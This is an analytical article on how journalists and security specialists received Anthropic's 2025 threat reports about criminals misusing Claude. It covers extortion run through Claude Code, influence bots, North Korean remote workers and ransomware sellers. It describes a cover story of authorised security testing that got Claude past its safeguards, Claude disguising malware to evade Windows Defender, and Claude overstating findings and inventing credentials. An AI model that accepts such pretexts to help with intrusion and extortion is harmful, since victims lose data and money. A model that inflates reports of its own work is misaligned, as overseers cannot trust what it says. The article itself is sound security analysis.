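# Reception and criticism of the 2025 Anthropic threat reports co-authored by Ken Lebedev

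## What the two reports claim

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chat site, a programming interface, and Claude Code, a command-line tool that writes and runs code. In 2025 the company published two reports on criminals and propagandists who had used Claude. The first, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), or "the March report", came out on 23 April but has "March 2025" in its title. The second is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), or "the August report".

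Both are threat reports, which are common in computer security. In a threat report, a company that has watched attackers at work describes what they did, who they may have been and how others can recognise them. These attackers are usually called threat actors, a term for any person or group behind an attack, a fraud or a covert campaign. OpenAI and Google had also released reports on the misuse of their own models earlier in the year. A third Anthropic report, from November 2025, concerns an espionage campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Critics of Anthropic's threat reporting often have this separate report in mind.

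### Authors and dates

The last page of the August report lists Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein as its authors, as does Witts (2025) in *Anthropic*, an Expert Insights article dated 28 August. The report is dated only by month, but the entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in Malpedia, an online malware library, lists it under 27 August. Klein was Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, according to SC Media.

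The evidence of authorship is thinner for the March report because Anthropic's web page has no byline. The names come from The Hacker News (2025), which quoted Lebedev, Moix and Klein as the researchers behind a longer, separate report on the influence operation, one of the four March cases. Nothing on Anthropic's page shows who wrote up the other three. None of these sources shows which of the three men did what, so no particular claim can be credited to Lebedev.

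### How Anthropic finds its cases

A security firm usually investigates after an intrusion, using traces left on the victim's machines. Anthropic instead has the attacker's exchanges with Claude, and must infer from them what happened on computers it cannot see.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, part of its Safeguards organisation, does this work. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners who trade intelligence and public sources. The investigators then reconstruct what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, judge who it was, which is known as attribution. They ban the accounts, pass their findings to the people who build Claude's defences, and share some of them with governments and other companies.

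Much of the detection is automatic. Classifiers, which are screening programs, check users' requests for signs of harm and check Claude's answers before or after delivery. They can miss misuse because they look at one exchange at a time, and a great deal of it looks harmless in small pieces. Anthropic says that in one of its March cases, an honest programmer might have asked for some of the same help. A second method, hierarchical summarization, is meant to reveal patterns across exchanges. A model condenses each exchange into a short structured summary, then summarizes the summaries. Anthropic first described using this method to watch for abuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer.

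The third method is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic or language. Clio then groups conversations with similar topics, has a model write a title and summary for each group, and sorts the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse without reading anyone's messages. In one early case, Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial transcripts with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it sorts topics correctly, but little evidence of how many abusers it misses. To protect privacy, Clio also discards any group that comes from only one or a few accounts, which should make a lone criminal harder to spot.

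The leads behind the August cases came from several sources. Investigators found the campaign against Vietnamese targets, and apparently the large extortion case too, by actively looking for misuse, which Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting. Public reporting exposed the North Korean workers' accounts, and private exchanges with other organisations added more. Clio turned up a Russian-speaking malware developer, although Anthropic does not explain how a tool built to hide individuals identified one. An independent researcher supplied the lead on a romance-scam bot. By this account, the standing automated systems did not flag the two most serious intrusions, and Anthropic built detectors for that kind of activity afterwards.

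### The March cases

Anthropic gave most prominence to an "influence-as-a-service" operation, a business that used fake social media accounts to spread political messages for paying clients. The operator had more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X, each with its own persona and political leaning. Claude wrote replies in the right language and drafted prompts for image generators. The operator also let Claude decide, post by post, whether an account should like, share, comment or do nothing, which Anthropic considered new.

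The Hacker News reported further details from the longer report. The researchers had identified at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Other material discussed energy security for European readers and cultural identity for Iranian ones. It also backed Albanian figures, attacked opposition politicians in an unnamed European country, and supported development projects and politicians in Kenya. The operator kept each persona's traits and past activity in a structured file, so that accounts would behave consistently over time and one person could manage many of them. The accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm when real users accused them of being bots.

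Anthropic reported that no post went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred long, quiet engagement over wide reach. The messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but the company said it had not confirmed a link to any state. The most quoted figure, contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, measures the bots' activity, and Anthropic gives no data on whether they persuaded anyone.

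The remaining three cases are shorter. A skilled developer used Claude to improve tools for collecting leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras, aiming to get into the cameras. A fraudster posing as a hiring manager used Claude to turn clumsy English into fluent English in messages to job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. A novice programmer went from simple scripts to malware with a graphical interface, starting from a toolkit that Anthropic thinks was probably obtained ready-made. Anthropic said it had not confirmed any real-world success in these three cases.

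The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, applies that caveat to all the cases. Its editors write in *Incident 1054* that Anthropic "could not confirm downstream deployment". This is correct for the camera, job fraud and malware cases, but not for the influence network, which was live on two platforms.

### The August cases

The August report is longer and its cases are more serious. Its lead case concerns an actor Anthropic labels GTG-2002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal tag for actors it has seen abusing AI. This person used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The report uses the term "vibe hacking" for this practice, in which an AI coding agent acts on victims' networks itself, where earlier models had only given advice. According to Anthropic, Claude searched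 for vulnerable systems, helped during live intrusions, sorted the stolen files, used victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The actor had given Claude standing instructions that presented all this as authorised security testing.

The full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations" within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In the summary on its website, Anthropic (2025) writes that the actor "targeted" at least 17, and some press accounts made stronger claims. Anthropic clearly believes that several were breached, since it lists data taken from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, but it does not say how many. One passage puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, while another has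 them occasionally exceeding $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. The prompts and ransom notes printed in the report are simulations that Anthropic's team wrote.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began work on a classifier for this type of activity and gave partners technical indicators. These are usually called indicators of compromise, and are traces, such as a file fingerprint or a server address, that others can use to recognise the same attacker.

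The second large case is about North Korean workers who get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities and send their pay home, in breach of sanctions. The scheme is older than today's AI models, and Anthropic cites an FBI estimate that it brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic adds details of the workers' daily requests. About 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was server-side work. Roughly 80% of the use was consistent with someone holding down a job. Some requests showed people struggling with basic tools or an English idiom, and Anthropic concluded from these that the workers could not do the work unaided. It doesn't say how many workers or employers were involved. Anthropic attributes the claim that the workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies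 to "public reporting" in the full report, but presents it as its own discovery in the web summary.

GTG-5004, an actor based in the United Kingdom, sold ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this business model, called ransomware-as-a-service, the seller supplies the tools and other criminals carry out the extortion. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic judged that the seller appeared unable to build or repair the difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic describes the advertisements and asking prices, but gives no sales count and reports no victims.

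Anthropic also describes a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets by an actor it calls Chinese. It bases this attribution on the actor's working methods, preference for Chinese in conversation with Claude, and choice of targets that suited Chinese interests in the region. The actor used Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, which *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes as a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. The tactics range from first reconnaissance to final damage. The count shows how widely the actor relied on Claude but not how far the intrusions got, and Anthropic's two texts differ on the latter. The full report says the actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems, while the web summary mentions only an attempt to compromise telecommunications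 infrastructure.

Two shorter entries differ widely in the strength of their evidence. In October 2024 a North Korean group known for fake job offers that hide malware opened four accounts. Automated checks immediately banned two, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt, so Anthropic's account of what the group wanted from Claude is conjecture based on the group's past record. The entry on the Russian-speaking developer has evidence from outside Anthropic's systems. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code, and the uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic reads this as a sign of possible active use.

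The report ends with four fraud cases: an actor who profiled victims from stolen browsing data, a shop for stolen payment cards, a romance-scam bot with over 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude among several models, and a seller of synthetic identities. The page on the synthetic identity seller repeats the text about the card shop word for word, so the report gives no details specific to that seller.

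### Observation, inference and prediction

Anthropic's best-supported claims are about what people asked Claude to do and what Claude produced, because it holds the records. Nearly everything else in the two reports is inference, including who the actors were, what they could have managed alone, and what happened to the victims. The company usually marks these inferences with words such as "appears", "likely" or "potentially", but not always. It writes in one sentence that the North Korean workers "do not appear to be able" to write code, and in another that they show "complete dependency". In the web summary, it writes that the ransomware seller "appears" dependent, then in the next sentence that the seller "could not" do the work. In the Vietnamese case, by contrast, the shorter text makes the weaker claim. The full case descriptions are a more reliable guide than the headings to how sure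 Anthropic was.

The reports' broadest claims go beyond the cases they describe. In March, Anthropic called its cases "representative of broader patterns" in its monitoring, but also said it had picked them because they clearly illustrated new trends. In August, it said its cases probably reflected behaviour across all frontier models, meaning the most capable ones from any company, though they came from the use of Claude. Anthropic described its selection more modestly in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the latest report in the series, saying that the cases there are not typical misuse and are the most notable and novel it has found. That description seems to fit the 2025 cases as well, which are evidence that certain kinds of misuse happened but poor evidence of how often.

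Most of the predictions extend trends described in the reports. In March, Anthropic expected people to let AI handle more of the work of running bot networks as agents improved. In August, it expected attacks like GTG-2002's to become more common because coding tools reduce the skill an attacker needs. It also thought a North Korean worker could now probably hold several jobs at once, and saw the potential for an "unprecedented expansion" of ransomware. None of these forecasts has a date or quantity, so they are hard to score.

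## How journalists and security specialists read the reports

### Coverage of the March report

The March report drew modest coverage, nearly all of it in the trade press and mostly about the bot network. The Hacker News devoted most of its article to the network and gave the job fraud and the novice's malware one bullet point each. Anthropic had invited this emphasis by calling the network the "most novel case" it had detected. The AI Incident Database lists four outside articles on the March report, all from trade or security sites, and one of them took its account from The Hacker News. The database's lists are a poor guide to the amount of coverage, however, because its entry for the August report, which was far more widely reported, has only three items.

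Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) compared the network with older cases. In 2024 Meta had reported more than 500 fake accounts linked to Israel-based STOIC, and OpenAI had described covert operations on its own platform as "evolution, not revolution". In this context, the network continued an established trade, but Claude's role in choosing what each account did was new.

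Few specialists offered an opinion. Clint Gibler summarised the four cases without comment in *North Korean IT Workers, How Sentinel One Defends Itself*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Gibler wrote much more about research in the same issue by the security company Okta on North Koreans who used generative AI to write CVs, practise interviews and translate messages. Two of Gibler's friends had just said they were dealing with such applicants. Specialists who read that issue would have found little surprising in the North Korean case that Anthropic reported a few months later.

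One researcher drew a practical conclusion from the March report in a blog post titled "Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!" (archived as AI Incident Database's *Report 5149*, 2025). IOCs are indicators of compromise, such as malicious files and server addresses, so the researcher is proposing that defenders treat attackers' prompts the same way.

### The August report as a warning

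The August report reached a general audience through coverage by Reuters, NBC News, Fox News and the BBC, whose article was titled *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*. Most accounts led with the vibe hacking case, which, unlike the March cases, had named types of victim, six-figure ransom demands and a catchy label.

The report also gave defenders good reason to worry about the speed of attacks. In a video about it, transcribed in a dataset on Hugging Face, Jacob Klein and Alex Moix describe an attack on a church. The attacker got in through the church's VPN, which lets staff connect from outside. Claude then looked for computers likely to hold sensitive data, such as those of administrators and financial staff, and collected donor records. Asked for an extortion plan, it suggested that the church might pay to keep its donors' names and gifts private. Claude moved from one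 victim to the next with little human direction. The two investigators argue that Claude Code could find and steal data before a person had time to review an alert.

If they are right, the case matters even if it was unusual. Many organisations rely on employees to read alerts and respond, and small ones may have nobody to do this. An attacker who can go through victims with so little effort also has less reason to skip small targets such as churches and focus on banks.

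Klein made a related point to The Verge, in remarks reproduced in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. Klein said that, with the help of AI agents, "a single individual can conduct" work that once took a team of sophisticated actors. Klein was talking about people who are already skilled, not claiming that anyone can now do this. Klein and Moix did the public speaking for Anthropic. Ken Lebedev appears to have made no public comment on the reception of either report.

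Several outside specialists were also alarmed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, called the extortion case "scary" and "a significant improvement over what was possible even a few years ago". Schneier wrote this beneath two paragraphs copied from Anthropic's web summary. He was judging how much the case would matter if Anthropic's account was accurate, and he added no evidence that it was. One reader, Clive Robinson, replied that "concerning" was the better word, because people had foreseen criminal uses of AI for decades and legislators had done nothing about them.

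Alina Timofeeva, an adviser on cybercrime and AI, told the BBC that "the time required to exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities is shrinking rapidly". Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said much the same in ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools*. Both may well be right, but Anthropic did not measure that time. According to the Hugging Face transcript, the attacker chose organisations whose VPN passwords they might already have or could guess, an approach that does not require a newly discovered flaw.

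The research and advisory firm Forrester gave the most detailed advice. Its *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* told heads of security to include AI-assisted attackers in their risk assessments, strengthen detection, test the skills of remote workers and watch for odd behaviour among them, and prepare for more ransomware. The strongest argument for acting on the August report is probably that most of these measures would also help against criminals who use no AI, so a company that followed the advice would lose little if Anthropic had exaggerated.

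Forrester's reading of the evidence is weaker than its advice. Right after describing the extortion case, it warned that AI lets attackers scale up "with minimal technical skill" and that the adversary might just be good at prompting. Anthropic, however, called that attacker sophisticated. The unskilled actors were in other cases, mainly the ransomware seller and the North Korean workers. Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion, because in its web summary it describes this skilled criminal and then predicts that such attacks will spread as AI reduces the expertise they require.

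Nivedita Murthy, a consultant at the security company Black Duck, told ITPro that Claude Code "had a wealth of information on which organizations were vulnerable", and advised companies to be careful about what information they give AI tools. The advice may be sound, but the case does not support it. By Anthropic's account, Claude found weak targets by scanning thousands of VPN connection points on the internet. Nothing in the case depended on companies having shared information with Claude.

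Some people quoted in the same coverage were less alarmed. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, told the BBC that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware attacks still begin with phishing emails or a search for software flaws. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* that attack methods had not changed much but were now "a whole lot easier, faster and cheaper for attackers". Klein also says in the Hugging Face transcript that cases like these are "very rare" on Anthropic's platform.

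These commentators disagree less than the headlines suggest. White accepted that AI agents help North Korean workers get hired, and Povolny's "faster and cheaper" is close to what alarmed Schneier. The open question between them is how much additional crime AI causes, which the August report does not quantify. Harsher criticism of Anthropic's threat reporting came later, mostly about the November report.

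### How the claims changed in retelling

Almost every account of the extortion case mentions 17 organisations, but the accounts differ on what happened to them. Anthropic's own wording had already changed from "potentially affecting" in the full report to "targeted" in the web summary, and in the video, according to the Hugging Face transcript, the actor "hit about 17 organizations".

Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* was among the more careful retellings. It kept the word "targeted", used "claims" to attribute the story to Anthropic, and reported that the hacker tried to extort "some victims". The BBC wrote that criminals had used Claude to write code that "could hack into" the 17 organizations, which leaves open whether they got in. The wording also makes Claude's role sound smaller than in Anthropic's account, whose main point was that Claude had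 carried out much of the attack itself.

Other outlets presented all 17 organisations as definite victims, although Anthropic never states that all of them lost data or received a demand. heise online's *Threat report*, which praised Anthropic for describing real events where other AI companies stay vague, stated that 17 organisations "were affected". The Verge's article, as OODA Loop reproduced it, described a "cybercrime ring" extorting data from at least 17 organisations and called them "hacked parties". Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* reported that the hacker used Claude to "research, hack, and extort" at least 17.

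Some coverage also misdescribed the attacker. Anthropic wrote of one cybercriminal, and Gizmodo reported Klein's view that the campaign seemed to come from an individual outside the United States. Infosecurity Magazine wrote of a "cybercriminal group", and The Verge referred to a "ring" only a few lines above Klein's remark about a single individual. This mistake is more serious than the others because extorting 17 organisations is ordinary for a gang, and the case was remarkable only if one person had done the work of several.

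Accounts also differed on the pace of the attacks. Daily Express, a Malaysian newspaper relaying NBC News, reported that they took place over three months, whereas Anthropic's full report puts them in "just the last month". Over three months, the attacker would have reached about six organisations a month, a third of the rate in Anthropic's report.

Reuters erred in the other direction. Sriram (2025) reported in *Anthropic thwarts hacker attempts to misuse Claude AI for cybercrime* that Anthropic had "detected and blocked" the hackers and that its internal systems had stopped the attacks. The article does not mention the 17 organisations, and readers could reasonably have concluded that nobody was harmed. Anthropic banned the extortionist only after the thefts. The North Korean malware group is the only actor in the report that Anthropic clearly stopped before any use of Claude. Sriram also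 wrote that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, but the full report includes the ransomware seller's dark-web and email addresses.

Some of this is the usual shortening under deadline, and some comes from Anthropic's less cautiously worded web summary, which the BBC, ITPro and Schneier all quoted. The BBC and ITPro also followed the summary in presenting the claim about North Koreans and Fortune 500 companies as Anthropic's own finding.

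### PromptLock

An unrelated announcement by the security company ESET added to the alarm. On 26 August, the day before Anthropic published, ESET said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock generated its attack code during the attack, whereas ordinary ransomware arrives with that code already written. It contained written instructions for a language model, OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss:20b, which turned them into small programs that searched the victim's files and could copy or encrypt them.

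Some details suggested that no criminal had made PromptLock. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a function for destroying files was unfinished and that the Bitcoin address in the instructions belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. ESET (2025) called PromptLock a proof of concept, meaning a program that shows something can be done, but insisted that the threat was "very real". Infosecurity Magazine covered the discovery and Anthropic's August report in one article, which made the two seem like evidence of the same trend.

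Researchers at New York University had built PromptLock to study whether a model could run a whole ransomware attack. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during its final tests. ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the program's origin two days after its announcement. Infosecurity Magazine added the correction to its article on 5 September. ESET still maintained that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which may be true of a prototype. Raz told CyberScoop that the story had spread so widely because the program "was presented as in the wild", meaning that real attackers were using it.

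The correction undermines headlines that treated PromptLock as proof that criminals had begun to use such software. It barely affects Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic had records of what its users had asked Claude to do, while ESET had a file of unknown origin and no victims. The software also differed. Anthropic described the British seller's ransomware as a conventional program that Claude had helped to write beforehand, and the extortionist in the vibe hacking case did not encrypt files.

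After PromptLock turned out to be a university prototype, SecurityWeek argued that AI-powered ransomware was real anyway, because Anthropic had caught someone using Claude Code for everything the prototype could do. But the prototype encrypted files, while this attacker only stole them. The August report is evidence of AI-assisted extortion and of ransomware written with AI, but it has no example of criminals using ransomware that queries a model as it runs.

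PromptLock weakens one minor piece of Anthropic's evidence. When the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, the company took this as a sign that it might be in active use. But developers also upload their own programs there to test them, as the New York team did. Anthropic's inference is still more plausible in the Russian-speaking developer's case, since the samples came from three countries, but an upload alone does not show that anyone was attacked.

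## Whether the claims can be checked, and whether the reports are publicity

### The backlash of November 2025

The best-known criticism of Anthropic's threat reporting concerns the report published on 13 November, not the two earlier ones. In it, Anthropic wrote that a spying group it labels GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Security specialists began criticising these claims within days.

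Critics mainly complained that Anthropic had given them no technical details they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that it had published no indicators of compromise, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack, a technology news site, reprinted one consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, known as djnn, wrote that a threat report should help others find the same attack on their own networks, so it normally lists the attacker's domain names, file fingerprints, phishing addresses and tools. Anthropic had mentioned network scanners and password crackers but named none.

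Some critics doubted that Claude had performed so well. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the attackers got nearly everything they wanted from a model when other users have to put up with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Anthropic had admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. Murray (2025) suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that this might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

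Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had taken the report seriously that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. LeCun thought Anthropic wanted freely available models regulated out of existence.

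Tentler's objection has little force against the August report. Anthropic never claimed in that report that Claude had worked almost alone, and in November it said the earlier extortionist had directed the operation throughout.

The admission about made-up results is more awkward, because Anthropic did not mention this problem in August. One exhibit in the August report imitates a summary that Claude wrote after a break-in, with ticks beside entries such as "Complete authentication database extracted". If Claude overstated its successes in September, it probably did so earlier in the year too. Anthropic should have had more evidence than Claude's summaries, since Claude Code passes the output of its commands back to the model, and the report lists specific kinds of stolen records. But Anthropic does not explain how it separated real thefts from made-up ones.

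### Why defenders want indicators

The complaint about missing indicators needs qualifying, because the August report contains a few. Murray explains that an organisation can search its own systems for published indicators to find out whether the same campaign hit it. As an example of good practice, Murray cites a recent publication on Chinese state espionage by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts abroad, which included detailed indicators.

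Indicators also let outsiders test a report. Anyone with a file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, can look it up on VirusTotal to see whether the file exists and when somebody first uploaded it. A company that finds a listed server address in its logs has confirmed part of the report without having to trust the author.

Published indicators would not show what the AI did, however. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's November report with one that the security firm Volexity had published with indicators a month earlier, about another group thought to be linked to China. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, but it inferred this from the pace and variety of the attacks and from some "nonsensical decisions". It warned that no single clue could prove it. Anthropic has records of the AI use but not of the damage. A convincing public case would need evidence of both, which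 none of the main August cases has.

### What outsiders can check

The amount of public evidence varies a great deal between the August cases.

| Case | What outsiders can look up | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, the extortionist | Nothing specific | The break-ins, the thefts and Claude's part in them |
| GTG-5004, the ransomware seller | Forum adverts, a dark-web address, an email address | That Claude wrote the software and the seller could not have |
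| Russian-speaking malware developer | Samples on VirusTotal, but with no hash to find them by | That the samples came from Claude |
| North Korean remote workers | FBI and industry accounts of the scheme | What the workers asked for and how much they needed Claude |
| North Korean malware group | Servers that other companies had already reported | The four accounts and the bans |
| Campaign against Vietnamese targets | Nothing specific | The whole case |
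| Romance-scam bot | The bot's Telegram name and an outside article | Very little |

The extortion case is among the hardest to check. Anthropic names none of the 17 organisations, and bracketed descriptions replace the names, sums and deadlines in the simulated ransom notes and instruction files. These exhibits include misspellings such as "AMMOUNT", so they may follow the originals closely, but readers cannot tell which words were copied.

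The text describes some of the attacker's methods. Claude disguised malicious programs as Microsoft developer tools, altered a known tunnelling program called Chisel to get past Windows Defender, and made ransom notes appear when a victim's computer started up. A defender could watch for any of this, but many attackers disguise their files, so a match would not identify this one. The contact addresses in the ransom notes would be better evidence. Anthropic says each note had its own address, but it published none of them.

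No victim, police force or security company appears to have publicly confirmed any of the 17 attacks. This is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it might seem, because a hospital that received one of these notes would know about the extortion but would have no reason to connect it with Claude. It may well have reported the breach without anyone making the link. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, now has an entry on the November campaign, but the entry doesn't amount to confirmation because it describes the campaign in Anthropic's own terms.

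The claims about the ransomware seller are much easier to check. Anthropic reproduced the adverts, the earliest dated 17 January 2025, and named Dread, CryptBB and Nulled as forums where the seller was active. It also reported that the program encrypts the first 256 kilobytes of each file and adds ".enc" to the file's name, which a researcher with a copy could check. This is good evidence that somebody was selling ransomware, but it isn't evidence that Claude wrote the software or that the seller would have been helpless without Claude, which is what made the case worth reporting.

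The Russian-speaking developer's malware should have been the easiest case to check. Anthropic cites samples on VirusTotal, but the report includes no hashes. A hash would have let outsiders confirm the upload date and perhaps examine the program. Leaving the hashes out does not seem to protect anyone's privacy, since a hash identifies a file rather than a person, and the samples were already on a public service.

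The general account of North Korean workers has plenty of outside support, including the FBI's estimate and Okta's research. Outsiders cannot check the claim that the workers depend completely on AI, or the breakdown of their requests. The entry on the North Korean malware group rests partly on servers and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. That earlier reporting supports the identification of the group but not the account of what happened on Anthropic's platform.

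For the campaign against Vietnamese targets, Anthropic gives its reasons for calling the actor Chinese but does not identify any victim, server or file. For the scam bot, one of the least serious cases in the report, Anthropic printed the Telegram name and linked to an article on the website Frank on Fraud, so readers could look at the service themselves.

The March cases offer even less to check, although Meta and X are in a position to confirm that the influence network existed.

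### The case for holding back

Anthropic has reasonable grounds for not publishing everything. The data the extortionist stole included patients' records, donors' details and export-controlled documents from a defence contractor. Naming a victim that had not gone public would add to the harm and might give the extortionist more leverage. An attacker who sees a server address published can also switch to another, which is a good reason to withhold addresses while the police are still investigating.

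Anthropic gave technical indicators from the extortion case to "key partners" and passed intelligence on the Vietnamese campaign to "relevant authorities". Sharing the evidence this way may have protected more people than publishing it would have, because a large security company can search thousands of customers' networks at once. But since Anthropic had indicators to share, it cannot defend the report's gaps by claiming it had none.

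Private sharing proves very little to the public, though, because Anthropic does not name the partners or say what they found. They may have matched the indicators to real break-ins, found nothing, or never looked. Smaller organisations are also unlikely to be key partners. The church in Klein and Moix's video would probably have benefited only if its security supplier was one.

Even if Anthropic published every indicator it has, outsiders still couldn't verify Claude's role, because the evidence for it is in the chat records. Anthropic can't simply release these, since they contain stolen data and working attack methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of problem. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", but that many of the relevant details should stay confidential. They therefore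 propose that independent auditors inspect the private material, in some cases on the company's premises and under strict non-disclosure agreements, and publish their conclusions.

The proposal covers AI companies' safety and security claims, including those about misuse for cyberattacks. For the August report, an auditor might read the extortionist's sessions, contact some of the 17 organisations and report how many had really lost data, without naming any of them. This would answer most of the reasonable doubts about the case. The auditor would need to be independent, and Brundage and colleagues worry about companies paying their own auditors.

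### Are the reports publicity?

The facts that alarm a head of security may also impress a customer. In August Anthropic wrote that with AI a single operator could "achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". A similar claim about legitimate work could be used to advertise Claude Code. In the entry on the romance-scam bot, Anthropic also reported that the bot's makers recommended Claude for its emotional intelligence.

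In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, published in Semafor the day after the November report came out, Rachyl Jones (2025) argued that Anthropic's disclosures had improved its reputation instead of damaging it. Jones wrote that the hackers' choice of Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek made Anthropic look like the leader in its field. Jones also cited research suggesting that the effect has limits, because people grow sceptical of vague or repetitive disclosures.

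On the day the August report appeared, Constellation Research, a technology research firm, wrote that Anthropic was "winning enterprise credibility with the transparency". The firm meant this as a compliment, but it shows that a report about criminals can help sell a product to large companies.

Other companies have the same incentive. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn that case studies from security companies and the trade press are far from objective, since their authors have "clear incentives" to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. They add that AI companies generally do not release the data behind their own reports. They call warnings that exaggerate a technology's power "criti-hype", and argue that these attract investors and encourage rules that only large, established companies can follow.

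Hughes and colleagues are discussing talk of superhuman AI, but their reasoning also applies to threat reports. If a government required every AI company to watch its users for signs of crime, Anthropic would already have a team doing this. A small competitor might struggle to pay for one, and a group that releases its model for anyone to download could not watch its users at all.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was criticizing Anthropic's approach to AI policy, not its threat reports, and the November report had not yet come out. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented his remark alongside doubts about that report.

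The charge of regulatory capture is weak when applied to the August report. Anthropic does not ask for any law in it. The closest it comes is suggesting "new frameworks for evaluating cyber threats", which is advice to analysts. The report would also be odd material for turning legislators against freely available models, because nearly all the criminals in it were using a commercial model that Anthropic controls and monitors.

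The reports also include details that are embarrassing for Anthropic, such as the nine-month Vietnamese campaign and the simple cover story that got the extortionist past Claude's safeguards. *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware*, a sceptical article on the August report, noted that Anthropic could point to only one case of successful prevention and compared banning accounts to whack-a-mole. Anthropic would probably have left much of this out of the reports if it had wanted only to advertise.

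Admitting failures may be good marketing for a company that sells itself on safety, as a critic could argue. But if boasts and admissions both count as evidence of a publicity motive, nothing Anthropic published could count as evidence against it. A motive also doesn't make a claim false. LeCun had a stake in the argument too, since he worked for a company that gave its own models away, and he may still have been right.

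A milder version of the charge fits the evidence better. Craig Jones, chief security officer at the security company Ontinue, wrote that the problem with Anthropic's research in general is "selecting and framing real risks" in ways that suit its commercial position, rather than lying. The choice of striking cases and the August report's bolder web summary both fit that description.

During the November row, The Stack retold a precedent from 2024. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had written that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code with very simple prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, checked the example and found that Opus seemed to have invented both the flaw and the repair. Clinton backed down and explained that the post was for a "broad, non-expert audience". Heelan could catch the mistake because Clinton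 had published something specific enough to test. The extortion case lacks checkable evidence, so a similar mistake there could go unnoticed, and this makes the commercial motive matter more.

### Disclosure in the September 2026 report

Anthropic now publishes more. A 2026 analysis draws on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. This gives a broader view than a few selected cases, but outsiders still cannot check the underlying records. The September 2026 threat report went further, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called it the company's most detailed account of misuse.

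That report has sections headed "Indicators of compromise". Across its cases, it lists attackers' internet addresses, domain names, Telegram group numbers and malicious app names. Anthropic also named several families of malware, and for one espionage case it referred readers to a Microsoft report from July 2026 on the same method of attack. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's account with that of a company that approached the problem differently, which they cannot do for the 2025 extortion case.

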